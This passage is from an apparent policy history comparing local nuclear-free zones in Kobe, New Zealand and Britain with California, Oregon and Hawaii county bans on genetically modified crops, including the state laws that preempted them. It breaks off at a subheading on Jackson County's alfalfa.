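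Port officials explained their decision to a council committee on the day the ship arrived. They had known of the planned visit since February 18 and had asked the Foreign Ministry about the ship. The ministry answered that the government had no doubt that the ship carried no nuclear weapons. After meeting with the US consulate, the city accepted this answer and never requested the certificate. These details come from a protest letter to Kobe's mayor by Junko Yoneyama (2025), president of the New Japan Women's Association. In a second letter, to the prime minister, she argued that the ministry's assurance had no basis because the United States still would not say which ships carried nuclear weapons.

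The ministry was very probably right about the Warrior, a 68-meter minesweeper. But the formula had worked because it applied to every foreign warship, so the city did not have to judge individual ships. Once officials accept the national government's word in place of a certificate, they will find it hard to reject the same assurance about the next ship. The city's own administration set the rule aside, without any court or parliament overturning it. The 1975 resolution was still in place during the visit, so the city could return to its old practice.

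### New Zealand's declarations

New Zealand was an ally of the United States under the ANZUS treaty of 1951, and its governments usually let American ships visit without asking whether they carried nuclear weapons. In 1980 two campaigners, George Armstrong and Andrew Beyer, set out to make the country nuclear-free one place at a time. They encouraged people to declare their homes, workplaces, churches and marae (Māori meeting grounds) free of nuclear weapons, put up a sticker and register the place with the organizers. The next step was to ask the local council to declare the whole town nuclear-free (Disarmament and Security Centre's *Nuclear Free Zones Campaign*).

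In March 1981, Devonport, the Auckland borough that houses New Zealand's main naval base, became the country's first council to declare itself nuclear-free. Christchurch became the first city to do so, in 1982. Larry Ross, a Canadian who had moved to Christchurch, ran a national committee from his house and supplied posters, stickers and a sample declaration. New Zealand had 64 nuclear-free zones by November 1983 and 86 in 1984, covering 61 percent of the population. By October 1987 it had 105, covering 72 percent.

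Some councils resisted. In Nelson, a petition with 700 signatures asked the city to declare itself nuclear-free and to stop welcoming foreign warships. Most members of the committee that considered it voted to keep the matter from the full council, according to The Prow's *The Path to Nuclear Free Nelson*. The request about warships would have changed what the council did, which a declaration alone usually did not. *A murmur of protest*, a March 1982 editorial in the Christchurch newspaper The Press, held in the Papers Past archive, quoted a scientist at the National Radiation Laboratory who called the local resolutions "a murmur of democratic protest" that meant nothing in practical terms. The editorial added that most supporters would probably agree with him and that there was no harm in making the point.

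Stone's history thesis on the zones, *Rebelling by any means possible* (2005), largely confirms this. The councils and harbor boards that declared zones could not enforce them, and most meant to push national governments toward disarmament rather than create a literal barrier. Stone, initially a skeptic, concluded that the campaigning needed to win a declaration mattered more than the declaration itself, because it could educate the public and strengthen the peace movement.

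#### From local zones to a national law

New Zealand's national policy changed quickly. In 1984 Marilyn Waring, a member of parliament from the governing National Party, said she would support an opposition bill to make the country nuclear-free. The prime minister, Robert Muldoon, called an early election. Three of the four main parties campaigned on anti-nuclear policies, and Labour won.

In early 1985 David Lange's new government turned away the USS Buchanan, a destroyer able to carry nuclear weapons, because the United States would not say whether it had any aboard. Washington then downgraded New Zealand from "ally" to "friend", according to *April 1982* from Te Papa, the national museum. In 1987 parliament passed the New Zealand Nuclear Free Zone, Disarmament, and Arms Control Act. The Act bars nuclear-powered ships from the country's internal waters and allows the prime minister to admit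 a foreign warship only if satisfied that it carries no nuclear weapons.

Kobe had asked visiting warships for proof that they carried no nuclear weapons, whereas New Zealand's law requires the prime minister to decide whether a ship carries them. An American ship can therefore enter without the US Navy disclosing what weapons are aboard. In November 2016 the destroyer USS Sampson became the first US warship to visit New Zealand in more than 30 years. Kobe's officials reached the same outcome in 2025 by relying on the Foreign Ministry, rather than on a procedure set out in law as in New Zealand.

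The zones could have caused the change in national policy. Dozens of councils had declared before the 1984 election, so candidates could see organized local support for an anti-nuclear policy. The Disarmament and Security Centre, a campaigning organization, believes the zones put significant pressure on national politicians. But at least 19 of the 105 councils joined after 1984. *Increase in nuclear weapon-free zones*, a December 1986 newspaper report on Papers Past, counted Dunedin as the 104th, almost two years after the government had refused the Buchanan. By then, new declarations did little more than support existing national policy.

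New Zealand's nuclear-free policy had other causes that predated Devonport's vote. The country had gone to the World Court in 1973 to challenge French nuclear tests in the South Pacific, and protesters had resisted visits by American ships. The Disarmament and Security Centre's *Legal Challenges to Nuclear Weapons from Aotearoa/New Zealand* gives these campaigns much of the credit for the policy, although the same organization praises the zones elsewhere. Polls recorded by the Global Nonviolent Action Database found that opposition to nuclear-armed warships rose from 32 percent in 1978 to 72 percent in 1983. The zones may have contributed to that rise, which overlaps with their first three years, but councillors were also responding to voters who had changed their minds.

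French agents sank the Greenpeace ship Rainbow Warrior in Auckland harbor in July 1985. The sinking hardened opinion and probably made the policy more difficult to reverse, but it came after the 1984 election and the refusal of the Buchanan, so it cannot explain either.

Party politics decided the timing. Labour already had an anti-nuclear bill in parliament, and one government member's support for it led to the early election. Many New Zealanders also wanted to keep the American alliance, so a different government might have dismissed the zones as a protest. *Citizen Advocacy* (2025), an article on the country's peace movement, credits the combined work of activists over several decades. The zones seem to have been one part of that work. They helped a national movement organize in places where it might otherwise have had little presence, but it is hard to argue that the ship ban depended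 on them.

### Britain's refusal to rehearse

British nuclear-free councils covered a similar share of the population but did not have the same success with national policy. In July 1980, Leeds passed a resolution against the nuclear buildup. On November 5, Manchester went further by calling on the government not to make or position nuclear weapons in the city, and asked other councils to follow (Yorkshire CND, *The Loss of Nuclear Free Local Authorities*). By March 1981, 13 councils representing about 4.6 million people had made similar requests, a defense minister told parliament (Hansard, *Nuclear Free Zones*). Labour won control of many councils in local elections that May, and the number of nuclear-free councils soon reached 60.

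Ministers did not accept that councils had any say over where nuclear weapons went. Kenneth Clarke, a transport minister, told parliament in 1981 that the phrase "nuclear-free zone" appeared to have no legal meaning. Lord Elton compared a council that declared one to "a bald man writing 'rain-free zone' on the top of his head". The government also pointed out that Moscow would not spare a town because of its resolution. Arnold's 2014 thesis, *British Civil Defence Policy in Response to the Threat of Nuclear Attack*, based largely on Home Office files, found that ministers at first saw no great threat in the declarations.

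The councils did have a say over civil defense, the preparations to protect the public from attack. A 1948 act and 1974 regulations required them to plan for it, and the national government relied on their staff and buildings. Many Labour councillors thought the plans worse than useless, because they suggested that people could survive a nuclear war and made one seem more acceptable. In June 1981 the Labour Party's national executive advised councils to do no more than "the bare legal minimum". The Greater London Council (GLC), Britain's largest local authority, stopped its civil defense exercises and training and suspended maintenance work on its wartime headquarters.

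When Coventry stopped its civil defense work in 1954, and the London borough of St Pancras did the same a few years later, the government sent in commissioners to do the work and charged the councils for it. The Home Office still had that power in 1981, but its officials doubted that using it would work because civil defense had become so closely tied to ordinary local services. The Scottish Office warned that the public would not support taking over a council's duties until the government had a credible civil defense policy.

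#### Hard Rock

The Home Office planned Hard Rock for the autumn of 1982 as the largest civil defense exercise since the 1960s. It was meant to test every county's arrangements in an imaginary conventional war followed by a nuclear attack. By October 1981 only four counties had declined to take part, according to Hansard (1981). By the following July, 20 of the 54 county-level authorities had refused, and seven more would take only a limited part.

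The councils could lawfully refuse because the 1974 regulations required them to draw up plans, but the Home Office had only invited them to the exercise. Their refusal had a direct effect because the government could not run a national test of local preparations without them.

Refusing to take part in Operation Hard Rock also required more of a council than declaring itself nuclear-free. By 1982 all eight Welsh county councils had made the declaration, and campaigners announced that Wales was the first nuclear-free country in Europe. Hansard's *Operation Hard Rock* lists only five of the eight among the councils that refused. Clwyd, the last of the eight to declare itself nuclear-free, in February, is not on the list.

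William Whitelaw, the home secretary, announced on July 14, 1982, that he was "not satisfied with the state of local planning" and had postponed the Hard Rock exercise (Hansard (1982)). The government never held it. The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND), Britain's main anti-nuclear group, had renamed the exercise "Hard Luck" and claimed credit for the cancellation. Eames (2019), in *"Hard Luck" for "Hard Rock"*, also attributes the cancellation to growing pressure from anti-nuclear activists.

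Whitelaw's private letters support most of that claim. In June he wrote to the defense secretary that planning was seriously deficient in wide areas of the country. He thought that holding the exercise would now do the government more political harm than postponing it, a judgment that is hard to explain without the refusals.

A Cabinet paper from July acknowledged that some Conservative counties had also done no more than the legal minimum. Huntingdon's Conservative council had called the national plans "absurd" in 1980 because it wanted money for public shelters. Arnold concludes that the national government was as badly prepared as most local authorities. The councils' refusals made the exercise impossible to hold, but they may also have saved the government from an embarrassing result. Subterranea Britannica's *Civil Defence in the 1980s* suggests that the refusals probably came as a relief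 to the government, because neither it nor the councils had anything to run the exercise with.

#### The regulations of 1983

The government responded by turning the invitation into a legal duty. The Civil Defence (General Local Authority Functions) Regulations, in force from December 1, 1983, required councils to make and update plans, provide emergency centers, train staff and take part in exercises. In the debate recorded in Hansard's *Civil Defence*, Andrew Hunter, a Conservative who supported the regulations, called them an attempt to "regain control of a deteriorating position". He cited the councils' chief executives, who knew of no other important legal duty that local government had failed to carry out.

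Some people outside the nuclear-free movement also opposed the regulations. Alex Carlile, a Liberal, favored civil defense but said the regulations left local taxpayers to pay for 513 emergency centers costing about £102 million, when the whole national budget for civil defense was about £69 million. Douglas Hurd, the Home Office minister, denied that the government would make councils build new centers on that scale. He pointed out that councils would have to survey buildings that could serve as public shelters, which earlier rules had not required. The regulations also introduced a duty to plan for evacuation. Critics had complained for years that the old policy did little to protect ordinary people, and the new rules partly addressed this complaint on paper.

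The regulations gave the government no new powers to enforce the duty against a council that disobeyed, and Hurd told parliament that ministers had "no appetite" for using the old ones. He hoped to persuade councils instead. By this time 155 councils had declared themselves nuclear-free.

Compulsion moved those councils from open refusal to minimal compliance, according to Wellcome Collection's *Nuclear Free Zones*. For example, before writing a war plan, a council would draw up "planning assumptions" about what an attack would do to its area. This took time, and a realistic account of the damage also supported the argument that planning was futile.

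A government questionnaire in May 1984 found wide differences in councils' civil defense work. In October 1986 the Home Office responded with a three-year program that set target dates every six months and threatened to withhold grants from councils that fell behind. An act passed that year also let councils use civil defense staff and equipment for peacetime disasters such as floods and chemical accidents, a use that hardly anyone objected to. The Yorkshire branch of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament reports that many councils set up emergency planning teams for this work.

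Arnold's thesis attributes the decline of nuclear civil defense in Britain chiefly to better relations with the Soviet Union after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985. Arnold accepts that the councils provoked the 1983 regulations and that the wider emergency role made civil defense more acceptable to them. Money had also limited what the government could carry out. Of the £69.7 million budget for 1984–85, only £11.1 million went to local government.

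### The missiles and the end of the British network

Nuclear-free zones did not keep nuclear weapons out of Britain. By the end of 1982, according to Yorkshire CND, more than 150 councils covering over 60 percent of people in England, Scotland and Wales had declared themselves nuclear-free, close to New Zealand's share in 1984. But Margaret Thatcher's Conservatives, who supported the deployment of American cruise missiles, won the 1983 election by a wide margin, and the missiles arrived at the Greenham Common air base that November. They left after the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to eliminate missiles of that type. The comparison with New Zealand suggests that the share of people living in nuclear-free zones is a poor guide to national policy, and that the party in power matters more.

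Britain still has nuclear weapons, and road convoys carry the warheads between Coulport in Scotland and Burghfield in southern England for refurbishment. Manchester's declaration started the Nuclear Free Local Authorities network, which later gave much of its attention to nuclear power and radioactive waste. Between November 2021 and January 2026, the network answered 42 official consultations from ministers, regulators and the industry.

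The network closed on January 31, 2026, after 44 years. In its last press release, Nuclear Free Local Authorities (2026) blamed cuts to council budgets, mergers that abolished some member councils, changes of political control and the departure of councillors who had championed it. Members' subscriptions had always funded the network, and they no longer covered the cost of a nearly full-time secretary. Because it depended on this money, the network could fail when councils stopped paying, even if they never repealed their nuclear-free declarations.

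Some of the British network's work continues through other organizations. Eighty-seven British cities and towns belong to Mayors for Peace, a worldwide network that Hiroshima and Nagasaki founded. The day before the British network closed, its members in Scotland, where Britain bases its nuclear-armed submarines, agreed in principle to form a new network with an office in Glasgow.

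## California's GMO-free counties

A genetically modified organism (GMO) is a plant, animal or microbe whose DNA scientists have altered in a laboratory, most controversially by adding DNA from another species. American farmers began growing modified crops commercially in the mid-1990s and soon grew most of their soybeans, corn and cotton from modified seed. Counties faced fewer legal obstacles in banning these crops than Oakland did in banning nuclear weapons, because local governments commonly regulate farming on private land and no military program was involved. But most of the California counties that passed bans had few or no modified crops.

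### Measure H

The first ban began with a dispute over labels in a grocery store. Els Cooperrider owned an organic brewpub in Mendocino County, a wine region north of San Francisco, and belonged to the Mendocino Organic Network, which had four members and $1,700 from farmers' markets. The other three sat on the board of the local food co-op and had failed to get it to label modified foods. Cooperrider thought a county could not manage a labeling law, since most of its food came from elsewhere, and suggested outlawing modified crops instead. The county supervisors declined to pass a ban, so the group collected signatures for a ballot measure. This history comes from *GMO-free America?* by Pechlaner, who interviewed people on both sides, mostly in 2009.

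Measure H made it unlawful to "propagate, cultivate, raise, or grow" GMOs in the county but did not restrict selling or eating them. It passed on March 2, 2004, with 57 percent of the vote. Some early reports gave 56 percent, based on an Associated Press count with 97 percent of precincts reporting.

The same AP story, in the Las Vegas Sun (2004), put the industry's spending at more than $500,000. A week later, O'Keefe's *Mendocino bans GM crops* reported nearly $700,000, with over $600,000 of it from CropLife America, a trade group for Monsanto, Dow and DuPont. Pechlaner, who had copies of the campaigns' disclosure statements, gives $700,000, compared with $120,000 for the supporters. The higher figure is more reliable because the AP was writing the morning after the vote. It comes to about $15 for each of the county's 47,000 registered voters.

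The industry's spending may have hurt its own side. Opponents had few local spokespeople, and their campaign let supporters present the vote as a county standing up to big business. Between 150 and 200 residents worked on the yes campaign at any one time, and they met in Cooperrider's pub. Wine-grape growers were the largest farm group and the most likely source of local opposition, but they had little reason to fight because about 30 percent of the sector was organic and new vines take around four years to bear fruit. The California Plant Health Association, an agribusiness group, sued over the wording of the ballot materials in December 2003 and lost.

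Lemaux, a scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, faulted both campaigns for claims that science did not support. Lemaux's *County GMO Ordinances* includes letters from the local newspaper. In one, the writer warned that the county would need checkpoints to inspect visitors' leather goods. In another, a mother blamed modified soybeans in her baby's intravenous food for weakening his chemotherapy.

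### Exemptions and enforcement

Measure H did not apply inside city limits or on land managed by state, tribal or federal agencies. Among microorganisms, it exempted only certain ones made by moving genes between bacteria, although Lemaux describes the exemption more broadly, as covering microorganisms in general. Pechlaner lists modified wine yeast among the products the ban was most likely to affect one day. The measure also wrongly defined DNA as "a complex protein". Opponents mocked the mistake, and Tony Linegar, who became the county's agricultural commissioner in 2009, worried that it might expose the ordinance to a lawsuit.

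Enforcement fell to that commissioner, who also carries out state farm regulations. Before the vote, a lawyer for the state agriculture department called Linegar's predecessor, Dave Bengston, and told him the state would not allow him to enforce a ban. Bengston replied that commissioners did many jobs outside the state farm code. Ten days after the vote, the department wrote to every commissioner in California about the use of state funds, listing the enforcement of county ordinances against GMOs among the activities that counties could not perform under the state code. Measure H stayed in force, but Mendocino had to find its own money to enforce it.

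For years the county did nothing to enforce the ordinance. Linegar found that it gave him no right to enter a property, offered accused growers no hearing, and did not define what would justify an investigation. He asked the measure's supporters to suggest warning signs, such as a crop thriving among weeds killed by herbicide, but they had not done so by the time Pechlaner's article appeared in 2012. Linegar said that when the county cut its budget, an unfunded program that neither the state nor the federal government required fell "way down in our priority list".

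### Votes in other counties

Mendocino's organizers held a workshop for activists from other counties, and five more bans came to a vote that year.

| County | Date | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mendocino | March 2, 2004 | Voters | Ban, 57% in favor |
| Trinity | August 2004 | Supervisors | Ban, 3–1 |
| Marin | November 2, 2004 | Voters | Ban, 61% in favor |
| Butte | November 2, 2004 | Voters | No ban, 39% in favor |
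| Humboldt | November 2, 2004 | Voters | No ban, 35% in favor |
| San Luis Obispo | November 2, 2004 | Voters | No ban, 41% in favor |
| Sonoma | November 8, 2005 | Voters | No ban, 45% in favor |
| Santa Cruz | June 20, 2006 | Supervisors | Ban, 5–0 |
| Lake | October 21, 2008 | Supervisors | Ban, 3–2, later invalidated |
| Humboldt | November 4, 2014 | Voters | Ban, 59% in favor |
| Sonoma | November 8, 2016 | Voters | Ban, 56% in favor |
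| Fresno | November 2004 | Supervisors | Resolution supporting modified crops, 5–0 |
| Kings | February 2005 | Supervisors | Resolution supporting modified crops, 5–0 |
| Kern, Solano, Sutter, Tulare | April 2005 | County governments | Resolutions supporting modified crops |
| Stanislaus | August 2005 | Supervisors | Resolution supporting modified crops, 5–0 |
| San Benito, San Joaquin | February 2006 | Supervisors | Resolutions supporting modified crops, 5–0 each |

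By 2006, twelve county governments had passed resolutions supporting genetically modified crops. The resolutions had no practical effect, but some came from counties with great influence in state government. Fresno County produced more than $5 billion worth of farm goods in 2007.

Humboldt County's 2004 measure failed more because of its wording than because of public opinion. It let the agricultural commissioner jail violators, a power that the state and federal constitutions reserve for courts, and its own backers told people to vote against it. A rewritten version, Measure P, passed easily in 2014.

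Sonoma's reversal is harder to explain. In 2005, voters rejected a ban of at least ten years by a certified count of 90,658 to 73,670, according to Ballotpedia's *Sonoma County "Genetically Engineered Organism Nuisance Abatement Ordinance", Measure M (November 2005)*. Dave Henson, who ran the campaign for the ban, told the Ecology Center that opponents had learned from Mendocino. The Sonoma County Farm Bureau and other growers formed a Family Farmers Alliance, so local farmers rather than Monsanto became the public face of the opposition. Its advertisements warned that people would lose cancer and HIV drugs. Henson called this a lie because the measure covered only living organisms that could reproduce, and no such drugs existed. He conceded that it might have blocked some future vaccines. KQED reported that Monsanto, Bayer and other chemical companies funded the no campaign in 2016, but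 the ban passed.

### What the bans changed on farms

Mendocino had no known genetically modified crops when it voted for its ban, according to Lemaux, Pechlaner and the AP. The same was true of Marin, a largely suburban county, according to the American Council on Science and Health (ACSH), which opposed the bans. In the Central Valley counties that passed resolutions supporting the technology, large farms were already growing modified corn and cotton. Growers of herbicide-resistant cotton did not have to use hoods or shields to protect the crop when spraying, which one supporter of the technology called "a huge cost savings" in GMWatch's *Debate over biocrops heats up in California* (2006).

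Butte and San Luis Obispo fit this pattern less neatly. Both had organized farm opposition, but Butte's came partly from rice growers who wanted to keep the option of planting modified rice, which was still on its way to market. The best predictor of whether a county banned modified crops may be whether it had a large group of conventional farmers who expected to use them.

In Lake County, just east of Mendocino, supervisors approved a ban on genetically modified crops by 3 to 2 in 2008. It then emerged that farmers in the county were already growing modified plants, which put the ban's legality in doubt, and it never took effect. In 2010 the supervisors passed a resolution to regulate such crops through a registration system.

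The best evidence that a ban affected growers comes from Humboldt. Bill Schaser, a spokesman for the 2014 campaign, told the North Coast Journal that the only modified crop anyone could confirm in the county was silage corn, which dairy farmers grow to feed their cows. There were rumors of alfalfa and beets. Few dairy farmers endorsed the measure. But the ordinance let people buy, sell and distribute modified products grown elsewhere, as Walters explained on election night, so a dairy could still buy the same feed from another county. Any effect on the total amount of modified corn grown was probably tiny.

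It was unclear in 2016 whether anyone in Sonoma County grew genetically modified crops, according to The Press Democrat's *Sonoma County voters pass Measure M, ban on GMOs*. Measure M gave any such growers one more season to plant the seed they held before they had to destroy it or take it out of the county.

Other effects are equally hard to find. Around 2009 a farmer near Mendocino wanted to plant modified canola for fuel, and activists pressed Linegar about enforcement, but the land lay outside the county. Accounts of the six surviving bans mention no fines, destroyed crops or canceled field trials. A ban might still have discouraged someone from applying or investing, which would leave little trace. Modified grapevines are the most plausible case. By 2004 regulators had received more than thirty proposals to test them in California, and opponents of the bans argued that vineyards might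 need them to fight Pierce's disease, a bacterial infection that kills grapevines.

Supporters also promised a commercial gain. Organic growers planned to use the law to sell to Europe, and Fetzer, one of the county's largest wineries, backed the measure. In interviews five years later, Pechlaner heard hopes of a benefit but no reports of higher prices for wine or produce. There was little reason to expect a higher price for wine, because nobody was selling genetically modified grapes anywhere in California, so the ban did not distinguish Mendocino wine from Napa wine. Organic growers already had certification to show buyers that they did not use modified crops.

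### Sacramento's attempts to override the counties

The industry turned to the state legislature, as it did in other states, and never sued to overturn Measure H. By the fall of 2005, fourteen states had barred their localities from regulating seed. The California bill was Senate Bill 1056, by Dean Florez, a Democratic senator from the Central Valley. It began as an air pollution bill, and the Senate passed it 31 to 8 in June 2005. A month later Florez replaced its contents with a rule that state seed law preempted local law (GMWatch's *Food fight in California* (2006)). The California Seed Association, a trade group, had sought the change.

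The new bill exempted the four counties that already had bans (Marin, Mendocino, Santa Cruz and Trinity) but would have prevented new ones. The Assembly passed it 46 to 19 in August 2006, but the Senate had approved only the pollution bill and still had to agree to the new text. Florez expected difficulty in the Senate and named just two Democratic senators as reliable votes, according to Capitol Weekly's *Florez's GE crops bill gets tentative Assembly approval*. The state associations of counties and cities opposed the bill. A lobbyist for local governments told the paper that her organization supported modified crops and objected only to losing local control over them.

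Negotiators tried and failed to pair the override with statewide rules for the crops. Becky Tarbotton of Californians for a GE-Free Agriculture, a statewide campaign, thought agribusiness would have no reason to bargain once the threat of county bans was gone. The legislative year ended without a Senate vote. The California Assembly Committee on Agriculture's *2005-06 Legislative Summary* gives the bill's last status as "Re-referred to Senate Committee on Rules".

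Eight years later the override did become law, with far less attention. Assembly Bill 2470 started in 2014 as a technical bill about seed labels. Legislators added the override late in the session, and the seed association was the bill's only supporter for most of its passage, according to *A Win for Locals* (Spector, 2016), written for the Center for Food Safety, an advocacy group that had supported the bans. From January 1, 2015, no city or county could adopt or enforce an ordinance regulating "plants, crops, or seeds" without the consent of the state's agriculture secretary. Older ordinances remained enforceable (California Legislature, 2014). Humboldt's voters approved Measure P eight weeks before the law took effect. The measure's supporters called the state law "a sneak attack on local democracy", the Lost Coast Outpost reported.

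The 2014 law was repealed just as quietly. Mark Leno, who chaired the Senate's budget committee, put the repeal into Senate Bill 839, a long budget measure that also banned breeding captive orcas, and the governor signed it on September 13, 2016. The state association of counties supported the change, which it considered closer to what legislators had originally intended (CSAC's *Resources Budget Trailer Bill Sent to Governor* (2016)). Sonoma voted on its ban eight weeks later. Under the 2014 law, that ban would have needed the secretary's consent.

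California's government therefore blocked new county bans for about 20 months, and none passed in that time. The public fight over Florez's bill had protected the counties in 2006 because thousands of people knew about it, but it gave them no lasting legal protection. A later legislature could take away their power to pass bans in a bill that few people were watching.

### Symbol or challenge to national policy

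Pechlaner examined whether county bans could weaken a national policy that favored genetically modified crops, and concluded that they had not changed it. Bans across California might have forced higher levels of government to respond, but too many counties voted no. She argues that most of Measure H's effects went beyond its legal result. It inspired campaigns elsewhere, made more people aware of the crops, and led indirectly to a state law.

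Pechlaner's best evidence is Assembly Bill 541, signed in September 2008. The law protects farmers from liability when small amounts of a patented modified plant turn up in their fields without their knowledge, and it sets rules for how a company may take samples from a farm. Californians for a GE-Free Agriculture had at first opposed the Mendocino initiative because its leaders correctly expected the industry to seek a statewide override. But the group learned how the legislature worked by fighting that override, Senate Bill 1056, and its director, Renata Brillinger, told Pechlaner that it would not otherwise have attempted a state bill so soon.

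The original bill would have required disclosure of where modified crops grew, kept experimental drug-producing crops in greenhouses, and made manufacturers rather than farmers liable for contamination. The sponsors dropped these provisions to win over the California Farm Bureau. Brillinger called the result "only a tiny sliver" of what her group wanted. But she traced the law back through the override fight to the county votes, which is better evidence of the votes' influence than timing alone.

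Pechlaner has less evidence for her wider claim that the bans added to national uncertainty about the technology. She offers no measure of opinion outside California and cites a state ballot measure on food labeling that voters later rejected, in November 2012. The backlash is easier to document because other states passed seed laws in apparent response to the California votes.

Critics thought the bans had little practical effect. The ACSH noted that Marin had no modified crops and therefore no opposition campaign, and it regarded Butte and San Luis Obispo as the only real contests of 2004. The Global Farmer Network's *The Results Are In* counted 171,773 votes against bans and 143,797 for them in the four counties that voted that November. The total is a little unfair to the bans' supporters because it includes Humboldt, where the measure's authors had disowned it. Even New Rules, a group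 sympathetic to local control, called Mendocino's ban "more symbolic than practical".

The critics are more convincing about what farmers planted than about politics. CropLife spent $600,000 in a county with none of its members' crops, which suggests it thought the vote mattered. Its spokesman said after the vote that the industry would "grind to a halt" if every county regulated it. The companies feared that bans would spread to counties where their customers farmed, but in California that did not happen. Humboldt's campaigners acknowledged on the website of Moms Across America that having few genetically modified crops "undoubtedly made the process easier". They contrasted their county with Hawaii and southern Oregon, where seed companies had more to lose.

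### The bans in 2026

The six county bans appear to remain in force: Mendocino, Trinity, Marin, Santa Cruz, Humboldt and Sonoma. AgWeb's *Calif. Ballot Measure Creates Largest GMO-Free Zone in U.S* put their combined area at 13,734 square miles in 2016, but this is roughly the counties' total area, including cities and federal forest where bans such as Mendocino's and Sonoma's do not apply. Since the repeal, the section of state law that once blocked new bans has contained only a sentence reserving the agriculture secretary's power to declare a plant invasive. Santa Cruz County kept its ban when it amended the chapter in 2019, and the city of Arcata, in Humboldt County, re-enacted its own ban the same year.

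A rule listed in a county code may not be enforceable. As of 2017, Mendocino County's *Title 10A Agriculture* lists both the GMO ban and a ban on aerial spraying of phenoxy herbicides. Voters passed the spraying ban in the 1970s, and the state legislature later overrode it.

The bans also differ in how they treat gene editing, which can change a plant's own DNA without leaving foreign DNA in it. Mendocino's ban covers organisms whose DNA someone has altered "with non species specific DNA", according to the text in GRAIN's *Ordinance of the County of Mendocino California USA prohibiting GMOs*. It probably wouldn't cover a grapevine with one of its own genes switched off. That is open to dispute, because the editing tools often enter the plant as bacterial DNA, which breeders remove afterward, and the ordinance does not specify whether temporary additions count.

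Humboldt's wording is broader than Mendocino's, covering any organism whose DNA has been altered by genetic engineering, and its offspring. Arcata's is nearly the same. Gene editing fits the ordinary meaning of "genetic engineering" whether or not foreign DNA remains. The same edited vine could therefore be legal in Mendocino and illegal in neighboring Humboldt. A commissioner in either county would have trouble detecting it, because a small edit can look just like a natural mutation.

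## GMO bans in Oregon and Hawaii

California let its counties keep their bans on genetically modified crops and blocked new ones for only 20 months. Many other states barred local bans, often before any of their counties had tried to pass one. Counties in Oregon and Hawaii passed five ordinances on modified crops in places where farmers or seed companies were already growing them, and only one survived in court.

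### State seed laws

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group in which state legislators and companies agree on model laws, responded to Mendocino County's vote within three months. ALEC's *Biotechnology State Uniformity Resolution* (2004), which its board approved on May 31, cited the Mendocino ban and warned that thousands of local governments might add their own rules. It argued that most of these governments lacked the expertise to judge the technology and supported state action to stop such local rules.

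State legislatures moved quickly to displace local rules on modified seeds and crops. The Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology's *State Legislative Activity Related to Agricultural Biotechnology in 2005-2006* (2007) counted 16 bills to do so. Nine became law, in Georgia, Idaho, Indiana, Iowa, Kansas, Michigan, North Dakota, Oklahoma and West Virginia. These nine were a third of all the agricultural biotechnology measures that states adopted in those two years, and Pew traced them mainly to the bans in four California counties. A campaigners' release, GMWatch's *Agribusiness Targets State Legislators to Pre-empt Local Laws on Seeds* (April 2005), also lists Pennsylvania and South Dakota.

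Later counts of states that ban local seed laws are less certain. Mother Jones' *29 States Just Banned Laws About Seeds* (2017) includes California, which had repealed its ban the year before. The American Seed Trade Association, which supports the state bans, counted 26 in *State of the States*, an undated note probably from early 2017. Montana and Texas passed bans later that year, so 28 is a reasonable estimate.

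The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 863* (2013) bars local governments from passing or enforcing measures that inhibit or prevent the production or use of seed or its products. This includes rules on planting, growing, harvesting, labeling, storing and transporting seed, as well as requirements that farmers give notice when they use it. A county may still decide what grows on land it owns.

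Other states left local governments a little more power. Nebraska's law preserves the power of cities and counties to pass zoning regulations, according to FindLaw's *Preemption of local law*. Montana's governor added an amendment that lets local governments require farmers to tell their neighbors about modified seed. The Texas law covers "cultivating plants grown from seed". Critics feared this would stop counties from limiting irrigation in a drought, and they won an amendment protecting local water restrictions.

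Oregon's text is almost word for word the same as ALEC's *Pre-emption of Local Agriculture Laws Act*, and the dates suggest that ALEC copied Oregon. *Oregon's GMO Sellout*, published by PR Watch, an outlet that campaigns against corporate influence, reports that the Oregon bill first appeared in February 2013 and that John DiLorenzo, a lobbyist for the farm-chemical trade group Oregonians for Food and Shelter, reportedly took credit for drafting it. ALEC considered its model that August. At the time, an Oregon legislator and an executive of CropLife America, the group that had paid for most of the Mendocino opposition, co-chaired ALEC's agriculture subcommittee. The model still opens with findings by "the Legislative Assembly", which is what Oregon calls its legislature. Some states passed their seed laws eight years before the 2013 model, so those laws cannot have borrowed from it, although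 Mother Jones reports that nearly every state seed law does.

Supporters of these laws argue that local rules would be impractical. Don Steinbeisser Jr., who farms in Montana, testified that many growers have fields in more than one county and would struggle with different rules in each. The Texas Farm Bureau argued that the state has scientists and a county does not. Judith McGeary, of the Farm and Ranch Freedom Alliance in Texas, replied that a problem in one corner of a large state may never get the legislature's attention. Her point is strongest for crops that cross-pollinate, because the damage depends on the terrain and what the neighbors grow. But neither Texas nor Montana had a campaign for a local GMO ban under way when it passed its law, so legislators were acting against something that might happen and had no local rule to judge.

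### Two Oregon counties and one exemption

On May 20, 2014, voters in Jackson and Josephine, neighboring counties in southwestern Oregon, approved bans on growing genetically modified crops. The ban won 66 percent of the vote in Jackson, according to the Center for Food Safety's *Judge Upholds Jackson County's Ban on Genetically Engineered Crops*, and 58 percent in Josephine, according to the Associated Press's *Oregon appeals court keeps blocking county's GMO ban* (2017). Only Jackson's ban survived in court, because the state law exempted it but not Josephine's.

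Jackson County got the exemption because its organizers had started early. They collected enough signatures for the ballot in January 2013, and a bill to override them reached the state senate the next month. The senate passed it in May, but it stalled in the house and seemed dead by July. That fall Governor John Kitzhaber, a Democrat, called a special session on public pensions and school funding, and Republicans wanted the seed bill in the package. Kitzhaber admitted that the bill had nothing to do with the session's purpose, but said, "Apparently, the Republicans needed it to get enough votes." Both houses passed the bill on October 2, 2013, and it took effect when he signed it six days later.

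Peter Buckley, who represented part of Jackson County in the state house, got the exemption into the bill during the last negotiations. It does not name the county, but it protects any measure that had qualified for a county ballot by January 31, 2013, and that voters approved on May 20, 2014. Only Jackson's measure met both conditions. Josephine County's organizers held their vote knowing that the new law forbade what they were proposing. Oregon's counties have some of the broadest home rule powers in the country, but those powers did not let them override an express state prohibition.

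This is about as close to a controlled comparison as the history of local bans offers, because the counties are neighbors and approved their bans on the same day by comfortable margins. It is a good but imperfect test of how a state override affects a ban's legal survival, since the early organizing and political connections that won Jackson its exemption might also have helped it defend the ban without one.

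#### Jackson's alfalfa

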